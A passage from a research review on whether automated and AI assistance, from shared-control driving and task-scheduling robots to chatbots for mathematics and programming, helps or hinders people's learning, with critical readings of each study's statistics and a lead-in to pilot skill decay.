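The sense of agency is harder to judge because the experiment did not measure it as Ueda and colleagues did. A volunteer who builds a kit by hand has no reason to doubt who built it. If a small contribution is enough to keep the feeling of control, as it was with the joystick, people might feel responsible for their own jobs but take little interest in the rest of the schedule.

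Complacency could become a larger problem on a factory floor than it was in the laboratory. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found it in people who had other work to do, as a robot's human teammates always do. The laboratory volunteers had worked with their robot for one session, so they had little time to learn that it was reliable. A worker who has followed the same robot's schedule for six months without a mistake has good reason to concentrate on the next kit and stop checking what the others are doing.

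## Learning a control skill or a job while a robot guides it

A factory worker who has stopped checking the robot's schedule can still build a kit because they learned the job first. New workers, and learner drivers in cars that correct the steering, have to learn while the machine is already helping. Researchers have studied this mainly with steering, parking and balancing tasks, in which software changes the learner's movements as they happen. There is much less evidence on people who learn a job from a robot that assigns the work. In both cases, how much people learn seems to depend on how the machine responds to their mistakes.

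### Blended control and the credit for a result

Software for shared control often takes a weighted average of two inputs:

a = α·a(expert) + (1 − α)·a(learner)

Here a(expert) is the action the software would take, a(learner) is what the person does, and a is the command that reaches the vehicle. The weight α runs from 0, where the learner has full control, to 1, where the software does. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) uses the same formula for a robot arm that a person with a disability steers with a joystick. Someone using the arm to open a fridge may not care whether they could have done it without help, but a learner should, because the help will stop.

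Suppose α is 0.8 and a bend needs the wheel turned 10 degrees to the left, but the learner misjudges it and steers 5 degrees to the right. Counting left as positive, the car receives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 degrees, so it runs a little wide but gets round. It would have received 10 degrees if the learner had steered perfectly, and 8 if the learner had kept the wheel straight. The learner's 15-degree mistake therefore changed the car's steering by only 3 degrees.

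The learner wrongly steered right, but the car still went round the bend. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang et al., 2026) argues that useful help can lead learners to credit a good result to their own wrong input. This is an example of credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a result. A learner who knew α and the car's true steering angle could calculate the software's steering angle as (7 + 0.2 × 5) / 0.8 = 10, but would not do so while driving round a bend.

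Joystick experiments by Ueda and colleagues suggested that people take credit for a machine's work, but the experiments did not test what participants had learned.

Blending also changes how the car responds. At α = 0.8, a learner who turns the wheel by 10 degrees moves the car's steering by 2 degrees. When the help stops, the same turn has five times the effect, so the learner has practised on a car that handles differently from the one they will drive.

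### The guidance hypothesis

Researchers who study how people learn movements described a related problem long before shared control was common. In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments in which people heard, after each attempt, how accurate their movement had been. Frequent feedback helped people during practice, but once it stopped, they could do worse than people who had received less of it. The review led to the guidance hypothesis, which holds that feedback guides learners to the right movement so effectively that they come to depend on it. They then neglect what they can see and feel for themselves, which is all they have without the feedback.

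A robot that moves a learner's arm gives stronger guidance than a spoken score. In *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction*, Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues (2019) cite several studies in which physical guidance interfered with learning, and others in which people made less effort because the robot was doing the work ("slacking"). They explain the interference by saying that the nervous system has to store both a sequence of positions and a way of correcting errors along the way, and that a learner has to produce the movement to learn the corrections.

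But Fitzsimons and colleagues also cite studies in which guidance worked well for tasks that were hard relative to the learner's skill, and for patients with severe impairments. In one task that depended on timing, guidance helped less skilled people more. Exaggerating people's errors, which is close to the opposite of guidance, works best for people who are no longer novices. This makes sense because a beginner who fails every attempt learns little from failing.

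Misplaced credit, dependence and slacking would all produce a low score once the help stops, but they need different remedies. Showing learners what the software contributed might correct misplaced credit, but it wouldn't help a learner who had stopped trying. The results of the experiments below mostly don't show which of these causes is responsible.

### Estimating where a learner can learn

The 2026 paper *Proximal State Nudging* is named after its method, which tries to keep the safety of blended control while avoiding its harm to learning. The researchers work at Stanford, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Toyota Research Institute. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, described the gradual loss of control skills through over-reliance as a significant concern with shared control.

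The method borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called the gap between what a learner can do alone and what the same learner can do with help the zone of proximal development. Srivastava and colleagues apply this to a state, meaning the learner's situation at one moment, such as the car's position, angle and speed. They estimate how learnable a state is by comparing two expected rewards:

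φ(s) = expected reward from s with help − expected reward from s without help

Suppose the reward for a stretch of track runs from 0 to 100. On a straight, a learner might score 95 alone and 97 with help, a gap of 2. In a bad spin, the scores might be 5 and 8, a gap of 3. If the learner has drifted slightly wide before a bend, the scores might be 40 and 80, a gap of 40, so the method treats this as the state where the learner has the most to gain. The researchers then rescale the gap to lie between 0 and 1.

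The software next considers several possible routes a few steps ahead and gives each one a score:

J = w₁ × (average learnability along the route) + w₂ × (task reward for the route)

Srivastava and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. If a tidy line into the bend has an average learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, it scores 0.55. A wider line with a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6 scores 0.65. The software takes the first action on the wider line and plans again from there. This steers the learner towards a harder situation than a program that optimized only for speed would.

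The method also reduces the software's help in the states where the learner has most to gain. The weight on the software's input becomes α′ = α(1 − φ), where φ is the learnability of the state. With α = 0.8, a learnability of 0 leaves the weight at 0.8, while a learnability of 0.5 halves it to 0.4. In the steering example, the car would then receive 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1 degree to the left, so it would hardly turn, and the learner would see that steering right had been a mistake.

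The weak point is the estimate of learnability, which measures how much the help improves the immediate result. It relies on the learner learning most where that improvement is greatest, which could be false when strong help is given in states far beyond the learner's ability. For example, software that does 80% of the steering may rescue a car from a situation that no novice could handle, and the large improvement would give that situation a high learnability score.

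### Simulated learners and an override rule

Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on simulated students, programs that learned by trial and error to land a spacecraft in a simple video game. They trained each student for 300 landings and compared the new method with plain blending, no help and two earlier methods.

One of these was a rule that Bragg and Brunskill designed in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) for what they called learning-compatible performance support. An action's Q-value is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The software compares the Q-value of the learner's action with that of the best action. If the gap is below a threshold, the learner's action stands. Above the threshold, the software may substitute the best action, and it is more likely to do so when the gap is larger. With a threshold of 20,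 for example, a learner who would lose 5 points by firing an engine slightly too early would see the result, but the software would probably overrule a learner about to lose 120 points by crashing.

The learner therefore still experiences the consequences of small mistakes but is mostly protected from those of large ones. Bragg and Brunskill reported much better learning, along with a high level of support, in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task. But the rule needs accurate Q-values, which are much harder to obtain for a real car than for a small video game. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that the rule assumes the learner updates Q-values as a program does, and people may not learn that way.

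Simulated students trained with the new method landed better on their own than students trained with any of the other methods or with no help. Students who had no help learned slowly and crashed often. The researchers gave the software's input a weight of only 0.1. Higher weights did not improve the landings students made with help, and they made the students' unassisted landings worse.

### Two driving experiments

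The researchers then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, for two experiments in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each experiment had three groups of 10. One group practised with the new method, another with plain blending at α = 0.8, and the third alone. Everybody drove unassisted before and after practice, and the researchers took the change in their performance as the gain in skill.

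In the racing experiment, participants drove a simulated copy of the two-mile track at Thunderhill Raceway Park in California. They drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more laps alone, each in under three minutes. The researchers measured lap time, how closely the participants' route matched an expert's and how smoothly they used the controls. The estimate of learnability was highest around a tight turn near the end of the track. There, the software would guide a slower driver to take the turn wide and a faster driver to concentrate on the part after the tightest point.

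In the parking experiment, participants had to park in a 13-metre gap between two cars. They made two attempts alone, four practice attempts, two more alone from the same kind of starting position, and a final two from a new angle. The software chose where to begin the manoeuvre and steered the learner towards that point. Every option had the same reward, so only learnability affected the choice.

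| | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over plain blending | Lap time improved about 5 times as much | More than 7 times as much, from the unfamiliar angle |
| Gain over practising alone | Closer to the expert's route and smoother, but less improvement in lap time | Greater improvement in parking time and collisions, mainly clear from the unfamiliar angle |
| Collisions in practice, against practising alone | Under half as many | Under 60% as many |
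| Collisions in practice, against plain blending | Both low | More than with plain blending |

Plain blending kept people safe, but those who practised with it improved their lap times least. People who practised alone collided most often and improved their lap times most. They did significantly better on lap time than people who used the new method. The new-method group did significantly better than they did on the other two measures of racing. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people who practised alone concentrated on lap time and ignored other parts of good driving. That may be right, but participants had been told to improve their lap times.

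People's comments after parking fit the point about a changed car. Those who practised alone mostly said they had learned how sensitive the steering wheel was. Those who used the new method were more likely to describe strategies, such as where to turn the wheel.

### How far the driving results go

The multiples of 5 and 7 are a poor guide to how large the gains were. A ratio of 5 could mean gains of half a second and two and a half seconds, or of two seconds and ten. Each person's score also came from an average of two attempts before and two after, so a single bad lap could change it a lot, and each group had only ten people.

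Nobody tried the unfamiliar parking angle before practising, so the "gain" for that angle is the difference between early attempts from a familiar position and later ones from a new position. Comparing the groups is still fair because they faced the same change, but seven times the gain is hard to interpret when the two tests differ in difficulty.

The racers also practiced for less than six minutes and were tested in the same session, which lasted about an hour. The researchers recommended longer studies of whether the skill lasts. A few laps may be enough to learn where a track narrows, but most people take weeks to learn to drive.

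The new method changes several things at once, including where people practise and how much help they get. The researchers compared it with plain blending at only one weight, 0.8, although their simulated students had done worse at weights above 0.1. A lighter constant blend might have helped people nearly as much. The driving experiments could not show whether choosing learnable states adds any benefit beyond that of giving less help.

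The researchers fitted the racing estimate of learnability by linear regression to 50 demonstrations by novices. A linear model can only rise or fall steadily as a measurement such as speed increases. Unless they transformed the measurements first, which they don't mention, the model can't represent learnability as highest when a state is neither too easy nor too hard. The method may have worked for some other reason, such as taking learners along a more varied set of racing lines.

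Srivastava and colleagues say they aim to reduce skill atrophy, but their participants were still learning. The blending group ended with smaller gains than the other groups, which is evidence that they learned the skill more slowly. The experiments did not test whether trained experts lose a skill they already have.

### A robot that blocks wrong movements

Fitzsimons and colleagues tested a robot that never makes the correct movement for the learner. Right-handed participants sat with their left arm strapped to a powerful robot arm and watched a simulated cart with a pendulum hanging from it. They had 30 seconds per attempt to swing the pendulum up and balance it upright by pushing the cart from side to side.

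About 60 times a second, the software compared the participant's push with what a good controller would do. If the push was acceptable, the robot moved freely with the arm. If not, the robot cancelled the push with an equal and opposite force, and the cart kept moving at the same speed. The participant felt the resistance but got no hint of what to do instead, and could still fail.

Learners can tell which results they caused much more easily under this arrangement than under blending, because only they speed up or slow down the cart. When a push is blocked, they also learn immediately that it was wrong, whereas under blending the same push might be part of a success.

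In the first experiment, 28 people each made three sets of 30 attempts on one day. Eighteen had the robot's help during the middle set, and the other ten practised alone throughout. The software used a lenient test, blocking a push only if a good controller could not make up for it in the next moments. The groups' scores changed differently over time on three of the four measures (p = 0.0135 for the time to reach balance, p = 0.004 for error), but not on how long people kept the pendulum balanced. The people who practised alone levelled off, while the error of those the robot had helped kept falling after the help stopped.

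The second experiment used a stricter test, which required a push to go in roughly the same direction as the controller's. This help raised the success rate from 35% to 79%. A week later, the researchers tested whether the skill had lasted by comparing 20 people who had trained with help and 13 who had practised alone, with no one receiving help this time. The two groups took about the same time to get the pendulum upright and balanced it for about the same time. The group that had trained with help had a slightly lower error (0.621 against 0.629, p = 0.0499) and kept the pendulum near the top for more of the time (p < 0.001).

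Fitzsimons and colleagues concluded that people learned more with the robot's help and kept the skill for a week. The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because their tests treated 990 attempts from 33 people as separate observations, which makes small differences look more certain. In an analysis that accounted for the individuals, the overall difference between the groups was not significant on any of the four measures. The group that practised alone also caught up by the end of the second session.

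The trained group had never tried the task unaided before the second session, yet it did about as well as people who had already practised alone for 30 attempts. So the help at least did not leave people worse off afterwards, and it more than doubled their success during practice. Plain blending in the racing experiment also made practice safer, but those drivers gained less.

Blocking wrong inputs works for a pendulum because failure does no harm. A car that only ignored the learner's wrong turn would drive straight on and leave the road. Fitzsimons and colleagues mention that the software could replace a wrong input with the controller's, which would be safer, but they chose not to because they wanted people to be able to fail.

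### Learning a job from a robot that assigns it

The robots described so far changed the learner's movements. A robot that schedules a team instead decides which tasks each person gets, and so which tasks they practise. *Coordinating Human-Robot Teams with Dynamic and Stochastic Task Proficiencies* (Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020) tested how a robot should assign these tasks.

The analysis covered 90 people who worked in pairs, with a robot called Sawyer fetching kits for them. In each of five rounds, the pair built six parts of a Lego model, and Sawyer assigned three to each person. People got quicker at parts they had built before, so Sawyer estimated a learning curve for each person and used it to plan the next round.

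A scheduler in this position can keep giving people the parts they have been fast at, which researchers call exploitation, or try them on parts they have not built, which is called exploration. Exploration takes extra time at first, but it helps the robot learn who is good at what and gives people a wider range of practice. Liu and colleagues compared pure exploitation with a strategy that explored heavily in the early rounds and a middle strategy whose exploration faded gradually.

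Liu and colleagues measured improvement as the average reduction in a pair's finishing time over rounds two to five, relative to round one. A pair that took 12 minutes at first and then 10, 9, 8 and 8 would have improved by about 27%. The strategy made a significant difference overall. Pairs improved most under heavy exploration, but they improved significantly less under the middle strategy than under either of the others, so more exploration did not always mean more improvement. They suspect that the middle strategy settled on a schedule before it had tried enough of the alternatives.

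The statistical evidence is weaker than the article implies. The article reports p = 0.00359 for the effect of strategy, but the accompanying test statistic (χ² = 6.668 for three groups) gives a p-value of about 0.036. That is almost exactly the p-value reported for a second analysis, which compared 27 pairs with similar first-round times and in which heavy exploration beat both other strategies.

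It is also unclear how much of the improvement was learning. A pair finishes when its slower member does. If one person needs 12 minutes for three parts and the other needs 8, Sawyer can swap a part between them so that both take 10, and the pair improves by two minutes without anyone building faster. The measure combines the effect of such swaps with real gains in skill, and nobody tested the participants on building alone afterwards.

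Liu and colleagues also expected that people who had tried more assignments would have better situational awareness of how the robot was planning, and would therefore trust it more. They did not measure awareness, and trust did not differ significantly between the strategies overall. People rated their working relationship with the robot higher under heavy exploration than under pure exploitation. Some of that difference may come from how the robot, Sawyer, announced its plans, because only when exploring did it tell people that it wanted to mix things up.

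The Sawyer robot led in every group, so the experiment compares ways for a robot to lead. It can't show whether people would have learned more by dividing the work themselves.

### Which kinds of leading get in the way

The methods differ most clearly in what happens when a learner makes the steering mistake described earlier, turning 5 degrees right in a bend that needs 10 degrees left:

| Method | What the car does | What the learner can find out |
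|---|---|---|
| Plain blending, α = 0.8 | Steers 7 degrees left | Almost nothing, because the car gets round |
| *Proximal State Nudging*, α = 0.8 and learnability 0.5 | Steers 1 degree left | That the car nearly failed to turn |
| Bragg and Brunskill's override rule | Steers 10 degrees left if the software steps in, 5 degrees right if not | The result of a small mistake, but perhaps not of a large one |
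| Blocking, as in the pendulum task | Ignores the turn | That the turn was wrong, but not what was right |

Software seems to harm learning most when it supplies a large, constant share of every movement. The learner then succeeds regardless, can't learn from mistakes and has little reason to try harder. The racing experiment and the simulated landings both support this. The evidence from people still comes from only one small experiment on lap times, because the parking results were clear mainly when people parked from a new angle.

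Reducing the help as the learner improves is probably better than using a fixed blend of human and robot control, which gives an expert as much help as a beginner. The reduction doesn't need a timetable. In the pendulum experiments, the robot blocked wrong pushes, so it blocked fewer when a person was doing well and would have blocked more if that person had tired and made more mistakes.

A machine that chooses what a person practises seems to do less harm than one that supplies the movement, and may even help. In the parking experiment, people who practised from starting positions picked by the software coped better with an unfamiliar angle than people who had practised alone. Liu and colleagues also got their best results by varying the work. A scheduler that always gives people the tasks they do fastest would reduce that variety, and a worker who had built the same three parts for six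 months might not know how to build the other three.

However, people can only practise the decisions they make. Participants in the parking experiment still turned the steering wheel, and Sawyer's teammates still built by hand, so both groups could improve at those tasks. But Sawyer's teammates did not decide who should build which part, which they would have to do if the robot broke down. Five rounds may have made them faster at building without teaching them to plan a round themselves, and the researchers did not ask them to plan one.

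## Learning to solve problems when an AI system supplies the steps

Sawyer's teammates could get better at building because they still did the building themselves, but a student who copies a chatbot's answer to a fraction problem may get no practice. Several recent experiments have tested how well people do alone after working with a chatbot. The tasks are school mathematics, programming, reading and puzzles, which are very different from factory work. But some of these experiments are much larger than those with robots, and they offer some evidence on whether it matters if a machine tells people what to do or explains the situation and lets them decide.

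### Why the test comes after the AI has gone

In most of the experiments, people solve a few problems alone, practise with or without an AI system, and then solve new problems alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, expresses the result that matters as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, a person's unassisted ability after practice minus their unassisted ability before it.

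Scores from practice with AI reveal little about a person's own skill, just as a plant's output under automatic control reveals little about its operators' skill. Higher scores can even go with weaker skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people play the board game Othello with an AI assistant and then without it. Those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (a rank correlation of −0.307, on a scale from −1 to 1).

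The experiments also need a group that practises without AI, because people improve with practice anyway. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who never used AI went from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute in under an hour. Without that comparison, a group that improved by 50% with AI would have looked successful, even though it would have improved more without AI.

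Researchers can randomly assign who gets an AI system and how it responds, then attribute differences between the groups to the AI. But they usually let people decide what to ask it. If people who ask for answers do worse later, the answers may have harmed their learning, or those people may have been less able or less interested from the start.

### What happens when researchers hand out the AI

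*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the students were reviewing mathematics they had already covered in class and could use their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, which included teacher input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school.

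Fan reports that GPT Base raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had also practiced without it. Despite its gains in practice, the GPT Tutor group did only about as well as those students.

Some of the harm from GPT Base may have come from students studying wrong answers, rather than from the tool doing their thinking. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, a news report on the trial, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and most students asked it for the answer. GPT Tutor had both the teachers' input and a rule against giving answers away, so the trial can't show which of the two protected its users.

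Wrong answers from the AI are a less likely explanation in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), because their assistant could write complete, correct code for both tasks. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and was told to work as fast as possible. Half had the AI assistant during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

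The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the researchers give the figure as 17%. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The AI group was not significantly faster. The other group learned more even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task.

The gap between the groups was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, and smallest on reading code. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how that group learned to debug. The researchers had not planned this breakdown by skill, so it is weaker evidence than the total score. If the pattern holds up, AI assistance does the most damage to the skill people need when an AI system's code goes wrong.

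In other experiments, AI assistance improved learning. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to receive ChatGPT's mathematics hints, a human tutor's hints or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human tutor group.

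### Lost skill or lost persistence

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. During practice, half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solution to every problem already loaded. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. They included a button for skipping problems to find out whether people who score badly after AI assistance lack the skill or just give up sooner.

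The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the published averages, dividing the share of problems solved by the share not skipped:

| Experiment | People (AI, control) | Solved (AI, control) | Effect size | Skipped (AI, control) | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% | 71%, 83% |
| Fractions, second | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% | 79%, 83% |
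| Reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% | 83%, 90% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking GPT-5. Together with failed attention checks, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the control group kept fewer weak participants.

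The second experiment screened people with a pretest instead. The effect on solving fell by more than half but was still significant (p = 0.019), while the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.239). The evidence for lost persistence therefore depends heavily on the reading experiment, where the difference in skipping was significant (p = 0.008), but the skip rate in that experiment included people who answered in under five seconds, too fast to have read the text.

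Counting only the attempted problems removes about 30% to 45% of the gap in each experiment, so skipping seems to explain some of the lower scores but not most of them. This calculation probably makes the AI group look better than it should, because people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong. Liu and colleagues call skipping a measure of persistence "independent of ability", which is too strong, since someone who can't see how to start a problem has more reason to skip it.

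The control group probably had an advantage because it had just warmed up on a dozen problems that the AI group had largely handed over to the AI. People are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The difference between the groups is missed practice, which is closer to a skill that never formed than to one that decayed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people might give up sooner because ordinary effort feels slow after instant answers, and because people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. Some participants may also have resented losing a useful tool. The control group in the second experiment lost a sidebar too, but that sidebar only showed solutions they had already seen.

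These participants had nothing to lose by giving up, because their pay did not depend on their answers. An operator whose plant is overheating has a strong reason to persist, so persistence might drop less in a real takeover, but any lack of skill would remain. All three experiments also tested people immediately. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people in which those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. A temporary reluctance to make an effort could hardly last that long.

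### People who ask for answers

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted 24 of them by how they used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
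| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the first twelve AI users averaged about 33% and the other twelve about 69%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports an average of 67% for people without AI in its summary of the experiment. So half of the AI users learned about as much as people without AI, and the rest learned about half as much.

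The programmers chose how to use the AI, and people who like to understand their code might have scored well however they had worked. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people.

The second fractions experiment shows how much these choices can mislead. Of the people who had GPT-5, the 61% who reported using it mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who reported using it mainly for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who reported not using it solved 89%. The control group solved 77%. Liu and colleagues found no significant pretest differences between these groups and took this as a sign that they had started out alike.

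But the people who ignored the AI practised alone, much as the control group did, and scored 12 points higher than that group. The AI can't have caused that gap. These people were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and a pretest of three easy problems was too crude to detect the difference. Similar differences could explain why the people who asked the AI for answers scored 12 points below the control group. Comparing everyone offered AI with everyone not offered it avoids this problem because the offer was random, and that gap was only 6 points.

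Wu and colleagues randomly varied how many points people lost for each request for help, so that they asked for different amounts of help for reasons unrelated to their ability. The 124 participants had to put six objects in order from a set of logical clues, earning one point per solved puzzle. During the 20-minute middle phase, two groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one object. Each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A third group had no AI.

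The cheaper the help, the less people improved. From the first phase to the last, the group without AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 and the group with cheap help 1.32. But the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was significant only at p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, and a conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed, with the cheap-help group taking 112 seconds per puzzle and the group without AI taking 92 (p = 0.01).

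Wu and colleagues then estimated each person's underlying ability before and after, treating accuracy and speed as imperfect signs of it. With their average estimates put in, the model is:

change in ability = 0.668 − 0.531 × (ability before) + 0.125 × (share of time spent working alone)

Time alone is the part of each puzzle before a person first asked for help. Ability and time alone are measured relative to the average, so a person average in both gained 0.668. People who started out weaker gained more. One extra minute alone in the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. When the researchers replaced time alone with the number of requests for help, they found no association (0.0004).

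Someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks for three positions may therefore learn more than someone who immediately asks for one. But the plausible range for the time-alone effect was 0.002 to 0.246, which barely excludes zero. People also chose how long to think before asking, so the price no longer guards against self-selection in this result. Of the 124 participants, 75 never asked for help, including the whole group without AI, so they all had the same score for time alone.

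### The next move or an account of the board

An AI system that names the next move in a game is the closest analogue of a robot that assigns jobs, and one that describes the current state of the game is the closest analogue of a machine that informs people. Li and colleagues compared the two in experiments where 139 people played the end of a Connect Four game and 111 played the end of an Othello game. The researchers gave the AI assistant the best next move every time, and it shared the move with players who asked. The players then faced similar positions alone.

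In Othello, people did worse later the more often the assistant named the next move (a correlation of −0.243, p = 0.010) and better the more often it described the board (0.227, p = 0.017). Both associations are weak, each accounting for about 5 or 6% of the differences in players' rankings. Li and colleagues had not planned these two tests and did not adjust for having looked at five kinds of reply. An adjusted threshold would be 0.01, which the first result barely meets and the second misses. The software that labelled the replies also agreed only moderately with a person about which ones described the board.

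The players' messages gave a stronger result. In both games, people who explained their thinking to the assistant played better alone afterwards, with a correlation of 0.36 in Othello. Players who more often asked for moves did worse (a correlation of −0.22).

One player sent the assistant five messages, "where?!" and then "now?" four times, and finished the round in just over a minute. This player won with the assistant's help, taking 33 of the 64 discs, but averaged 24 alone. Another player asked about principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. That player lost badly with the assistant, taking 19 discs, and then averaged 36 alone, but complained that the assistant was not helpful. The researchers picked these two players as extreme cases, but their games suggest that people can dislike the kind of help that leaves them better off. Similarly, the Lego volunteers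 preferred the arrangement in which they knew least about their team.

The Othello players also did no worse alone than 100 people who had played every round without AI, finishing a negligible 0.25 discs ahead on average. Li and colleagues split the assisted players by how often they asked for moves and how often they thought aloud. Only the group that thought aloud most differed significantly from the people without AI, doing better by 1.78 discs. This is evidence that engaging with the assistant is associated with learning more, but not that being given moves leaves people worse off than practising alone.

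The Turkish classrooms provide better evidence on answers and hints, which were assigned at random. Hints avoided the harm there but did not improve exam results over the textbook alone. Too little direction can also fail. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which direct feedback led to revisions far more often than prompts to reflect, because novices often did not know how to act on the prompts. This fits the older research on physical guidance, which found that guidance helped most when a task was hard for the learner.

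The chatbots in these experiments took the lead only when users let them. Li and colleagues rewrote players' messages and resubmitted them to the assistant, keeping the rest of the conversation unchanged. Requests for the next move got more direct answers, while questions about the previous move got more descriptions of the board. A chatbot user can therefore switch from following to learning by rephrasing a question. Volunteers in the Lego team's autonomous arrangement had no such choice because the robot assigned every job.

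A coding agent writes and changes programs with little prompting, so its user doesn't have to work out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin studied people using a chat assistant, and saw them reread the instructions and reword their questions. They thought this effort might have helped people learn. They expect coding agents to reduce learning more, but they didn't test any.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

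A common objection to discouraging results about people working with AI is that the experiments give participants too little time, practice and feedback to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked this in 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback.

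People working with an AI tended to do better in the studies with feedback, and the difference was largest when the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the pair tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone (an effect size of 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, it did worse (−0.31). Explanations may help only if people can find out when the AI was wrong. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the range of plausible values for their effect included zero. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between them could explain the results.

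The objection is weaker against the experiments on unassisted performance, because several of them gave feedback. Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution after each mistake, and Wu and colleagues showed it after every puzzle. Their participants could learn the task, but they had little chance to learn how to use an AI system without losing practice, because most experiments lasted an hour or less. Someone who notices after a month that they can no longer write code alone might change how they use the assistant, or might not care.

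Berger and colleagues also found in three studies with detailed data that people learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had useful signs of when to trust it. This makes the pair more accurate while the AI is working, but a person can learn when to follow an AI without learning to do the task.

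## Whether trained pilots and doctors lose skills they already had

Most people in the chatbot experiments were learning something new or practising something they had never fully mastered. An airline captain with 15,000 flying hours has already mastered flying, so if the captain flies badly with the autopilot off, the obvious explanation is skill decay, the loss through disuse that Bainbridge feared in plant operators. Researchers have since tested working pilots and doctors, but seldom in a way that separates decay from other causes of low scores.

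### Why decay is hard to measure in working professionals

The cleanest way to measure skill loss is to score people when they are fully trained, stop them practising and score them again later. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did this with instrument flying in 1971. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that after four months without flying, pilots who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well could still do both. But their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly, including recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing the aircraft's position.

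An airline can't ground its pilots for four months to measure what they forget, and pilots who use automation keep flying while software does part of the job. Researchers rarely have scores from before the software arrived, so they usually compare pilots who have had more practice with pilots who have had less, though these groups also differ in other ways.

Bainbridge's worry that later generations would never develop the skill applies to pilots too. Friedrich (2021) repeats a concern from the 1990s that pilots who start out on highly automated flight decks may not get to develop much manual skill. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, present the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as a case of skill degradation. But in the passage they quote, the investigators blame a lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude,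 a skill the crew may never have learned.

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues warn in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that pilots who volunteer for studies tend to be more skilled. People also try harder in a simulator with an examiner behind them than on an ordinary working day. Both problems make professionals look better than they are, so a study that still finds weak performance deserves some attention.

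### Steering the aircraft and keeping track of it

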